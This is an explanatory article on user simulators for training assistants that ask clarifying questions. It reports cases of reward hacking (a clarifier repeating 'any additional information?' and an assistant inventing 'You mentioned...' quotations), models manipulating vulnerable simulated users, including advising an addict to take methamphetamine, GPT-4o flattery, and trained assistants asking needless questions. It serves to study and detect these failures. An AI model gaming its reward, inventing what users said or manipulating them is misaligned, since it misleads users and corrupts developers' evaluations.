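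An adversarial user, who lies or withholds information on purpose, could teach an assistant to check what users say. It could also teach the assistant to distrust honest people, or to stop asking questions because the answers are worthless. Real users mostly cause trouble by accident. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed customer-service conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The user was at fault in 62% of the human failures, through misunderstandings, ambiguity or following the task only partly, compared with 40% of the simulated ones.

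A fallible user is therefore a better model than a hostile one. Zhang and colleagues tested two fallible users alongside a cooperative one. The first answered the first relevant question vaguely and gave a full answer only if the assistant followed up. The second gave wrong or incomplete information and corrected it in the next message. The assistants then predicted the court's verdict and were scored on agreement with the real one (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Claude Opus 5 scored 0.52 with the cooperative user, 0.48 with the vague one and 0.45 with the self-correcting one, and two other models' scores fell in the same order. Each fallible user made only one mistake and would fix it, so real confusion probably lowers scores more.

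### Comparing simulators with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compares 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks in which an assistant changes bookings or orders in an airline's or shop's database. People played the customer in three conversations per task, and each simulator did the same job on the same tasks with the same assistant. The User-Sim Index summarises a simulator's faithfulness as the average of six scores out of 100.

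Four of the scores concern behaviour, and each averages several simple measurements. If a simulator does something at rate $M$ and people do it at rate $H$, the score is

$$\frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o wrote messages of three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, against 29% for people, so it scores about 7 on that measurement. The fifth score compares how often the assistant succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings users gave it. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of people with each other to find out what score is realistic.

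| Component | People compared with people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87 | 45 |
| How information is spread over the conversation | 98 | 87 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88 | 75 |
| Reaction to errors | 94 | 88 |
| Task success | 92 | 88 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 97 | 74 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The best simulator loses most of its points on style and ratings. For a developer training an assistant to ask questions, the second and third rows matter more, but the overall index could hide those scores. Even those rows describe only average behaviour. A simulator could match people on every average and still reveal everything when the assistant uses one particular phrase.

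The "easy mode" finding comes from the assistant's success rates, which were 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full, helpful sentences and finished in three. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong and more often suggested an alternative. Four models fine-tuned to act like users or other people produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, and the models' index scores were only 47 to 67.

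GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who used such ratings as the reward would be training the assistant to seem human to GPT-5.1 rather than to people. Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic score marked as failures, people judged 71% successful. Some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults, which may account for part of that disagreement.

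Seshadri and colleagues show that the result also depends on which model plays the user. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure varied by about three points between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a difference this large could easily exceed the gain from a new training method.

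Their study with people used 18 tasks chosen so that success in simulation averaged 50%. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) 39.4%, so the simulated average was about right for the first group but 11 points too high for the second. The gap between the groups was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age range.

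Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Tasks that failed in all five simulated runs succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants, while tasks that succeeded in three of five simulated runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time with participants. Chance explains some of the first gap, since a task with a one-in-five chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Still, the average gap across difficulty levels was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for the other group. An assistant trained with such a simulator may improve most for the people the simulator resembles.

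### Instructions to act more human

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how a simulator behaves with and without instructions to act more like a person. They gave GPT-4o the goals behind 600 real chatbot conversations, and a judge model compared its messages with the real user's. By default, GPT-4o matched the user's technical knowledge in 93% of cases, but it matched their writing style, manner, pacing and way of sharing information in only 6–8% each. Where one pupil wrote "can u list three things", GPT-4o wrote "Could you help me identify three such functions?" The researchers call this default the "formalism ceiling".

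Instructions about mood produced the opposite fault, "directive amplification", in which the simulated user overacts. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long with behavioural instructions as without them. When Zhu and colleagues removed these instructions from the retail tasks, the assistant's average success rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, so overacting had accounted for part of the benchmark's difficulty.

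Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they used their own findings to prompt GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for the worst-served groups. It seems safer to change one habit at a time and measure the others after each change.

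### When the simulator breaks its own rules

A simulator can also contradict its goal, misuse a tool or ignore its instructions. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), an extension of τ-bench, pairs of annotators checked every message from a simulator running on GPT-4.1.

| Task area | Conversations with a simulator error | Conversations with an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (from τ-bench) | 47% | 13% |
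| Retail (from τ-bench) | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom (new) | 16% | 6% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer operates a simulated phone through a small set of tools, which leaves less room for improvisation. A narrow role also helped in *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), where the simulator only answers clarifying questions from a short list of hidden facts. Reviewers found that it broke no rules in 97 of 100 conversations. A simulator that obeys its rules is easier to predict, though not necessarily realistic. Random errors mostly add noise to the reward, but an error that a particular wording reliably triggers is more dangerous because the assistant can learn to use that wording.

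### What each habit could teach

Before training, a developer can go through the simulator's habits and ask what a policy would gain from each.

| Habit of the simulator | What an assistant could learn |
|---|---|
| Treats a vague question as a cue to reveal more | Keep asking "Anything else I should know?" |
| Releases every detail a question touches | Put all the topics into one long question |
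| Gives most of the details in its first messages | Skip questions that people would need |
| Stays friendly when the assistant makes mistakes | Guess, or ask the same thing twice |
| Accepts the first reasonable suggestion | Stop asking early |
| Writes clear, complete sentences | Never check an answer that could mean two things |
| Invents preferences its prompt doesn't mention | Ask about trivia and act on the answers |

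### Four probes

Zhang and colleagues devised a short inspection that covers the simulator's habits most relevant to asking questions. Two legal experts chose one hidden fact in each of 72 cases. They wrote three probes for each fact, including a direct question asking for it, an indirect one asking for it in everyday language, and a broad one that mentions the legal topic without requesting a fact. For the fourth probe, they deleted the fact from the simulator's prompt and repeated the direct question. Each probe started from a fresh copy of the conversation.

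The experts agreed in advance on what a sufficient answer would contain and what else the simulator could reasonably disclose. They scored the shuffled replies for sufficiency, over-disclosure, and errors such as invented facts or contradictions.

| Probe | Appropriate answer | Over-disclosure | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Indirect | 91.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Broad | not scored | 5.6% | 1.4% |
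| Fact withheld | 93.1% (admits it doesn't know) | 2.8% | 4.2% |

This simulator did well, but the 5.6% comes from only four replies out of 72, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%. The two experts each spent ten hours on the inspection at $15 an hour. The total cost was $300, which is cheap compared with a failed training run.

The same probes work for the hotel booking. In this example, the hidden fact is that the traveller needs a step-free entrance. The replies below are invented, and the broad probe uses the general question that caused the problem earlier.

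| Probe | Question | What the reply contains | Over-disclosure | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Do you need step-free access?" | Yes, and a check-in after midnight | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect | "Would a few steps at the door be a problem?" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Broad | "Anything else I should know?" | A step-free entrance and a quiet room | 1 | 0 |
| Fact withheld | "Do you need step-free access?" | No, stairs are fine | 0 | 1 |

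A reply scores 1 for over-disclosure if it reveals any requirement beyond those the developer chose to allow, and 1 for invention if it states something the prompt doesn't support. Here, two of the four replies over-disclose and one invents. The developer has to decide beforehand how to score borderline cases. For example, "I haven't thought about it" is acceptable when the fact is missing, but "I don't mind" could be either an honest lack of preference or an invented one. Zhang and colleagues' experts disagreed most often about over-disclosure, on about one reply in ten.

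People sometimes mention a requirement when asked a general question, and a simulator that never did so would teach the assistant that open questions are useless. When using the broad probe, the developer should therefore also count the requirements recovered per question, and tighten the simulator's prompt until a general question recovers fewer than a specific one. Bringing the general question's count close to the human figure requires asking some people the same question.

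The probes check one reply at a time, using questions that experts wrote, but an assistant's questions change during training. A developer can partly allow for this by pausing training periodically to repeat the inspection with questions the assistant has started to ask.

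## Do question-asking assistants learn to exploit the simulated user?

Question-asking assistants can learn to exploit the simulated user, although researchers have documented it only briefly. Deng and colleagues describe an assistant that learned to ask one vague question repeatedly because their simulator kept rewarding it. Another team reports an assistant that attributed to the user things the user had not said, though this may not have earned it any reward. Neither team says how often the behaviour occurred. Two other groups checked their own trained assistants and concluded, from useful but incomplete evidence, that they were mostly not exploiting the simulator.

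### "Is there any additional information?"

Deng and colleagues trained a small language model, the clarifier, to help a customer-service agent on τ-bench. Each time the agent uses one of its tools, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is how much the question and answer raise the probability of the customer's true goal, and silence earns zero. In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers using a gift card. Asking whether she still wants the exchange earns −0.05, because her reply only repeats what she has already said. Asking how she wants to pay earns 0.65.

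At first, the simulated customer followed a standard prompt to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and sound natural. When asked a question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", it disclosed the next part of its goal. The clarifier quickly learned to repeat such questions. The instruction to reveal information gradually probably made this worse, because the customer usually had something left to disclose and the same question could earn a reward several times.

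This is a clear case of exploitation. The reward formula worked as intended, since each answer did make the goal easier to predict, but the simulated customer answered too readily. Deng and colleagues noticed the problem in preliminary experiments and report that it led to unnatural loops and to failures on tasks that needed precise details. They don't say how often this happened, and they did not test this clarifier with people. They assume that real customers would answer vague questions less fully, which is plausible, since even the law students who described cases from memory left out some of the decisive facts.

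Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt for training. The customer now answers "Anything else?" with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." If the clarifier outputs the placeholder text from its own instructions instead of a question, the customer replies "Who are you talking to?" That last rule suggests that the clarifier had done this in training, and an over-helpful customer may have rewarded even the placeholder.

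Deng and colleagues went back to the standard prompt for the final tests. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 before training, so it did not fall back on repeating vague questions. The agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%, a gain of about two tasks out of 115 in retail and two out of 50 in the airline domain. But they don't report the same test for a clarifier trained with the standard prompt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stricter customer. That customer is unrealistic in its own way, because it says "that's all" when it still has requirements to disclose.

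### "You mentioned..."

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that asks five questions about how someone wants an answer presented, such as how formal or detailed it should be. GPT-4.1 then writes the answer and scores how well it fits the user's hidden preferences. As a comparison for their own method, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using only this score as the reward. In one version, the simulated user was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each reply.

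That assistant learned to tell users they had said things they never said. One simulated user, an instrument maker from Kraków, wanted a medical explanation that grouped symptoms into patterns and let him go at his own pace. The assistant's first question began "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", and the other four opened in much the same way. By the fifth, the assistant was claiming that he knew about transfusion-related complications. The simulator never objected, and mostly replied that it had no strong preference or that the assistant should do whatever it thought best.

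Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their evidence is weaker than the label suggests. Four of the five replies contained nothing useful, and the assistant discovered neither of the user's preferences. Bose and colleagues also don't compare the scores of conversations with and without the false openings. The openings may just not have lowered the score. Training reinforces even the unhelpful words in an above-average conversation, and this simulator never gave a reply that would have discouraged the false claims. The habit could still hurt real users. Some would waste a turn correcting the assistant, and others might wonder whether it had confused them with someone else.

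Bose and colleagues identified the pattern in transcripts and print one of them. Their main comparison used a passive user, who gives a rating from 1 to 5 or says it has no strong preference. The printed questions from that version contain no false quotations, but they still aren't good. Eight users with different preferences all received the same first three questions. On maths problems, the assistant never changed its next question in response to an answer. In three of the four subject areas, its final scores were lower than those of a method that asked nothing and assumed average preferences, though one of those differences was within the margin of error.

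These fixed questions were a failure of learning rather than exploitation, since the simulated users answered truthfully. Bose and colleagues' own method avoids both problems by choosing topics from a list, using a statistical model of which preferences tend to go together. It doesn't write its own questions, so it can't invent a quotation.

### Targeted and generic questions

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, checked whether their assistant had learned to ask vague questions. Part of its reward measures how much the user's reply changes what the assistant does next:

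$$\text{information reward} = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, o) - \log \pi(a \mid h, \varnothing)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the assistant's next action, $L$ is the action's length in words or word fragments, $h$ is the conversation before the reply, and $o$ is the reply. ∅ is the text "No information found", which replaces the reply in the second term. The reward is zero if the reply makes no difference to the next action. An assistant might exploit this reward by asking broad questions, because a long reply can change its next action without helping with the task.

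The rest of the reward comes from success on the task. A "gate" balances the two parts. When several conversations from the same starting point all succeed or all fail, their outcomes don't show which replies were better, so the gate gives the information reward its greatest weight. The gate reduces that weight as the outcomes become more varied.

Kong and colleagues sorted questions on τ²-Bench into targeted ones, which requested specific information such as an order number, and generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" They compared the rewards for the two kinds, then repeated the analysis for an assistant trained without the gate.

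| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Advantage of targeted questions at matched response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
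| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions received more reward than generic ones, and this was not because they drew longer responses. Without the gate, generic questions received slightly more reward and conversations grew longer. So the danger Deng and colleagues describe also exists with this reward, but giving task success enough weight seems to contain it.

The matched questions were probably not typical, because the advantage at matched length is about twice the ordinary difference between the averages (0.156), and Kong and colleagues don't say how many matched questions there were. They also count "How can I help you today?" as generic, although it is a normal way to open a service conversation. The most important limitation is that only simulators answered the questions. An assistant could learn to ask targeted questions that a simulator always understands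 but a person finds confusing, and this analysis would count them as successes.

### An audit of 667 answers

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* provides stronger evidence because it includes a test with people. The researchers removed up to 15 details from a description of a photograph and trained an assistant to recover them by asking questions. The reward was the share of missing details in the assistant's final description. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per missing detail. When it couldn't ask any, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guesses.

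That leaves open whether the assistant had learned to ask well or to exploit the simulator. The researchers had a language model check the simulator's answers to two assistants, 667 answers for each. One had trained with a patient user, who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user, who could stop at any point.

| | Trained with a patient user | Trained with an impatient user |
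|---|---|---|
| Missing details in an average answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Answers that gave at least two missing details | 31% | 20% |
| Details the simulator volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that the assistants "do not simply exploit the simulator", since it volunteered so few details. But the prompt asked for one detail at a time, and 31% of the simulator's answers to the patient-trained assistant contained at least two. Those answers supplied at least 0.62 of the average 1.06 details per answer, or at least 58% of all the details that assistant received.

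Some of these answers are probably harmless. In one test picture, a road sign shows a horse and buggy, and their facing right counts as a separate detail, though anyone might mention both at once. The auditor also counted details that an answer only implied.

The figure for volunteered details may be low partly because naming a topic, such as the background, counted as asking for every hidden detail about it. This makes it hard to distinguish a good question about one topic from a broad request for everything. The auditor was also the same model as the simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it might interpret broad questions the same way. The researchers didn't audit answers to the untrained assistant, so we can't tell from the 31% whether training made such answers more common.

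The study with people helps settle the matter. 76 participants completed 456 rounds, in which they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop. With the patient-trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. Their results were also closer to the photograph. For example, the trained assistant's description gained 0.035 in similarity to the reference description, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant's.

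The trained assistant had learned to ask broader questions. According to a language model's summary of the transcripts, it asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more like "What should be included in the background?" People's answers to these questions were about 17 words longer. People therefore at least partly shared the simulator's tendency to give several details at once, so using that tendency was not exploitation.

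But the participants could see the photograph throughout, so they could answer a broad question by describing what was in front of them. A traveller booking a hotel has no such picture and may not think of the locked door at midnight. Broad questions could therefore work well in the photograph task and poorly in hotel booking, even with the same simulator prompt.

### How the reward shapes the exploit

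The assistant can only exploit a quirk that affects its reward, so different rewards encourage different habits.

Assistants rewarded for user satisfaction can learn to manipulate simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models with approval from simulated users as the reward. Some of these users were easy to manipulate. One model, acting as a therapist, advised a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

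An assistant that can ask questions can easily find out which users are vulnerable, though Williams and colleagues weren't studying clarifying questions. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those ratings came from real people, so a more realistic simulator would not have solved the problem.

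Newer work on clarifying questions mostly rewards progress on a task instead. An assistant rewarded for final task success can't benefit from pleasant conversation alone, but it can still benefit from an over-helpful simulator, because a user who recites every requirement makes the task easier. Final success also reveals little about which question helped. Kong and colleagues found that early in training on τ²-Bench, 76% to 81% of the groups of conversations had the same outcome throughout the group, which left the algorithm nothing to compare within them.

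Rewarding information gain after each question can help the assistant learn faster, but it can also speed up the learning of bad habits. Information gain is also a poor substitute for task success. When Kong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on information gain alone, its average score was 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training. Training on both information gain and task success raised the score to 0.481. Deng and colleagues also tried having a language model rate the quality of each question. The clarifier trained this way matched their main one on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the agent succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% without any clarifying questions.

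A reward can instead depend on the assistant's question and not on the simulated user's reply. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed information from exam-style questions and kept a checklist of what was missing. A judge model compared each of the assistant's turns with the checklist.

| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
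| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all the missing items at once | 1.0 |
| Gives the correct answer on the final turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2.0 |

This reward blocks the trick that Deng and colleagues observed, because "Anything else?" mentions nothing on the checklist and so should lose the assistant 0.8 no matter how much the simulated user reveals. The share of correct answers rose from 33% to 62%. However, a question earns the most reward when it covers everything, so the assistant could learn to interrogate people with a long list. The judge also plays the user, so it could misread a question in the same way in both roles.

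The scheme also seems to encourage unnecessary questions. On a separate set of requests, the untrained model answered every clear one directly, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. The published percentages fit a set of just eight clear requests, so the drop may come from only three of them. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version to correct users' false claims, and on that task it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of conversations, compared with 1% for the untrained model. The −2.0 penalty for answering early may be partly responsible, because the formula as written applies it even when the assistant already has everything it needs.

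Penalising each question, an obvious remedy, doesn't make a general question less attractive than a specific one. In the hotel example, suppose the penalty is 0.5. With the simulator, "Anything else I should know?" then has a net reward of 0.5 and a specific question 0.3, so the general question still scores higher. With people, the general question has a net reward of −0.2 and the specific one 0.3. Raising the penalty to 0.9 makes the problem worse, because only the general question then has a positive net reward in simulation.

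Penalising or limiting the number of questions also encourages the assistant to fit more into each one. In the photograph study's simulated tests, the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's when the number of questions was the same. The study's reward didn't penalise length. Penalising each item a question asks about might help, but it would also discourage some of the broad questions that worked with people.

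The table below lists behaviours a developer might see in transcripts. Only two of them, the repeated question in Deng and colleagues' study and the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' study, clearly earned reward. A simulator may tolerate or reward the others.

| Quirk of the simulator | Exploit | Visible sign | Likely effect on a real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a vague question as a cue to reveal the next item | Ask for "any additional information" repeatedly | The same question several times in one conversation | Says "no", and the missing requirement stays missing |
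| Goes along with false claims about what it said | Begin questions with "You mentioned..." | Quotations that don't appear earlier in the transcript | Has to correct the assistant, or loses trust in it |
| Answers every part of a long question | Ask about all the topics at once | Longer questions, and several details in each reply | Answers one part and overlooks the rest |
| Answers any number of questions without complaint | Keep asking after the request is clear | Questions about things the user has already said | Gets annoyed or gives up |
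| Gives high ratings in return for flattery or agreement | Identify susceptible users and tell them what they want to hear | Different advice to different users with the same problem | Receives harmful advice, especially if vulnerable |

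## Testing whether an assistant has overfitted to its simulated user

The training score can't reveal overfitting to the simulated user, because it rises whether the assistant is learning to serve people or to exploit the simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real environment on the same measure:

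$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The warning sign of overfitting is a gap between the assistant's scores with simulated and real users that grows during training. A large gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since an easy simulator produces one even for an untrained assistant. Measuring the gap directly requires testing with people, which is expensive, so developers usually start with cheaper tests.

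### A held-out simulator during training

A held-out simulator is one that the assistant never trains with. The developer pauses training at intervals and runs the assistant on new tasks with both the training simulator and the held-out one, which requires only some extra conversations. Unlike the probe listener in the Lewis game, the held-out simulator gets no practice with the assistant's messages before the test.

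*LOGIGEN* trained a 32-billion-parameter assistant on customer-service tasks that involve changing records in a database. The reward came from comparing the database with the correct final state, not from a judge's rating. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in two training runs, with its temperature set to 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0.1, the simulated user nearly always picks the likeliest word, so it gives almost the same reply whenever the conversation is the same, while at 1.0 its replies vary.

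The assistant trained with the near-deterministic, low-temperature user earned more training reward, and earned it sooner. The researchers tested both assistants on τ²-Bench throughout training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. Neither assistant had trained with GPT-4.1. The first assistant's retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked around steps 600–700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The other assistant's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first's, even though that assistant had earned less training reward.

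The low-temperature assistant still did well on the benchmark's tasks with the simulated user it had trained with, so it hadn't just memorised its training tasks. Success was measured by checking a database, so the assistant couldn't have raised its score through flattery. The researchers suggest that it learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. But the paper prints no transcripts from the experiment, and the assistant may instead have had too little practice with replies worded differently from DeepSeek-V3.2's. Either would lower its score with GPT-4.1. Because no people took part, we don't know how it would have done with them.

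The experiment also casts some doubt on the paper's main result. The finished assistant scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, close to GPT-5's 80.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user in the assistant's test and GPT-4.1 did so in GPT-5's. The assistant was therefore tested with the same user model it had trained with, although at the safer temperature of 1.0.

A developer who stops training when the assistant's score with the held-out simulator peaks has used that simulator to choose the assistant, so the peak score will be slightly too high. The final test therefore needs another simulator.

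### Held-out simulators with the same quirk

Falling scores on a held-out simulator are a useful warning of overfitting, but good scores are weak evidence against it, even when they come from several simulators. *MIMESIS* tested its assistants with nine simulated users that none of them had trained with. The assistant trained with the paper's own simulator beat the one trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine, by 29.5 to 26.1 on average. This is more reassuring than a win under one simulator, but the nine are not independent tests, so it is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

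Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even across developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

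A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent sources that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Nine simulators whose quirks had a correlation of 0.78 would be worth about 1.2 independent simulators. Forecasting isn't the same as playing a user, so these numbers only illustrate the danger of relying on correlated simulators.

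*MIMESIS* provides more direct evidence. With three frontier models playing the user on τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks. The figure with human users was 63.6%. A developer who compared only the three simulators would see close agreement and miss that all three results were about 20 points too high. The human figure matches the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, so it may come from that study. If that study's assistant was weaker than GPT-5.5, the true gap is smaller, but the three simulators still agree with each other.

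It therefore makes sense to choose held-out simulators of different types. A script, a simulator trained on human data and a role-playing simulator are less likely to share a quirk than three role-playing simulators from different companies.

### A cross-play matrix

A developer can also train a separate assistant with each of several simulators, then test every assistant with every simulator. This takes several training runs, but it shows whether each assistant's success depends on the simulator it was trained with.

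In the hotel example, this test requires three simulated travellers. The original is over-helpful, the realistic one answers as people do, and the generous one reveals 0.2 more requirements than a person would in response to any question.

| Simulated traveller | Specific question recovers | General question recovers | What the assistant learns to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-helpful | 0.8 | 1.0 | Four general questions |
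| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.3 | Four specific questions |
| Generous | 1.0 | 0.5 | Four specific questions |

Multiplying by four questions gives the matrix.

| Tested with | Trained with over-helpful | Trained with realistic | Trained with generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-helpful | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Generous | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, where the simulated user stays the same and the assistant changes. The first assistant wins by 0.8 with the simulated user it was trained with and loses by 2.0 with either of the others, which is the pattern of exploitation. Scores within a column also depend on how easy each simulated user is. The assistant trained with the realistic traveller scores 3.2 with that traveller and 4.0 with the generous one, though it asks both the same questions, because the generous traveller is easier.

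Testing each assistant only with its own partner would give 4.0, 3.2 and 4.0. The realistic traveller would look like the worst training partner, and the exploiting assistant would tie for best. The matrix can't detect a quirk that all the simulators share. With three over-helpful travellers, all nine scores would be 4.0, while the score with people would still be 1.2.

Suh and colleagues built a real matrix with five simulators. Part of it appears below, on a scale of 0 to 100.

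| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with a role-playing simulator | Trained with a human-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The human-trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second human-trained simulator, unseen in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Each gain is relative to the untrained assistant's score in the same row. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator but only 12 with the other two. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator gained 20 to 22 points with all three.

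In the 283-person study, people preferred the assistant with the 12-point gain to the untrained one only about half the time, even though the gain seemed to carry over to unfamiliar users. The matrix ranked the assistants correctly, but its scores came from the training reward, so habits that the training judges scored highly would have counted as gains in every row. All the simulators also started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

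### Auditing transcripts

A score can fall with a new simulator for many reasons, so someone has to read the conversations to find the cause. Reading takes more labour than running another simulator, but a small audit can accompany any of the other tests. For clarifying questions, four counts cover the habits most likely to matter.

| What to count | How to score it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
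| Generic questions | The question names no topic or detail | Their share rises during training |
| False premises | The assistant attributes something to the user that doesn't appear earlier | More than the untrained assistant produces |
| Repeated wording | The same question recurs in one conversation, or opens conversations with very different users | The questions stop depending on the answers |
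| Details gained per question | Hidden details in the reply, split into requested and volunteered | General questions gain as much as specific ones |

The audit should include conversations from the untrained assistant and from several points in training, shuffled so that the reader doesn't know which is which. Finding no false premises in 100 conversations means only that the true rate is probably below 3%.

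A test should count false premises separately because simulators may not object to them. Wang and colleagues warn that simulators tend to agree with an assistant's errors, and that training can exploit this. A successful outcome and a friendly reply are therefore not evidence that the premise was true.

It also helps to track who supplied each detail. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the important details in each conversation and mark whether the user or the assistant supplied them. They then compared the odds that a detail came from the user for simulated and real users, with equal odds scoring 100. If simulated travellers supply 80% of the details and real ones 60%, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The ratio between them is 2.67, so the score is 100 divided by 2.67, or about 37.

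Language models can do much of the counting, but automatic checks can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately added ten faults to simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work. Four existing sets of checks detected six, six, five and none of them. All four missed a simulator that favoured one assistant, which is worrying for anyone comparing assistants. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, though they designed those checks with these gaps in mind. But when only half the conversations had a user who approved broken work, none of their population-level measures could reliably distinguish the faulty set from the clean one.

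An auditor can do the same on a small scale, for example by inserting twenty invented "You mentioned..." openings into clean transcripts and counting how many the reader or the checking model finds.

When the audit finds a suspicious habit, the developer can change the one simulator rule that seems to reward it and rerun the finished assistant. The strict prompt from Deng and colleagues, under which the simulator reveals nothing in response to vague questions, works well here. In the hotel example, the assistant that asks four general questions would fall from 4.0 to zero, while one that asks four specific questions would stay at 3.2. This shows that the score depended on how the simulator answered vague questions, but it doesn't show how people answer them.

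### Substituting recorded human answers

Recorded human answers can help test for overfitting if someone has already asked people the same question. Suppose 20 travellers have answered "Anything else I should know?" and six of them (30%) mentioned a missing requirement. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 52%, so even 20 short answers are enough to show that the general question works less well on people than a specific question that succeeds 80% of the time. The developer can then replace the simulator's replies to the general question with randomly chosen human replies from the same task and measure how far the assistant's score falls.

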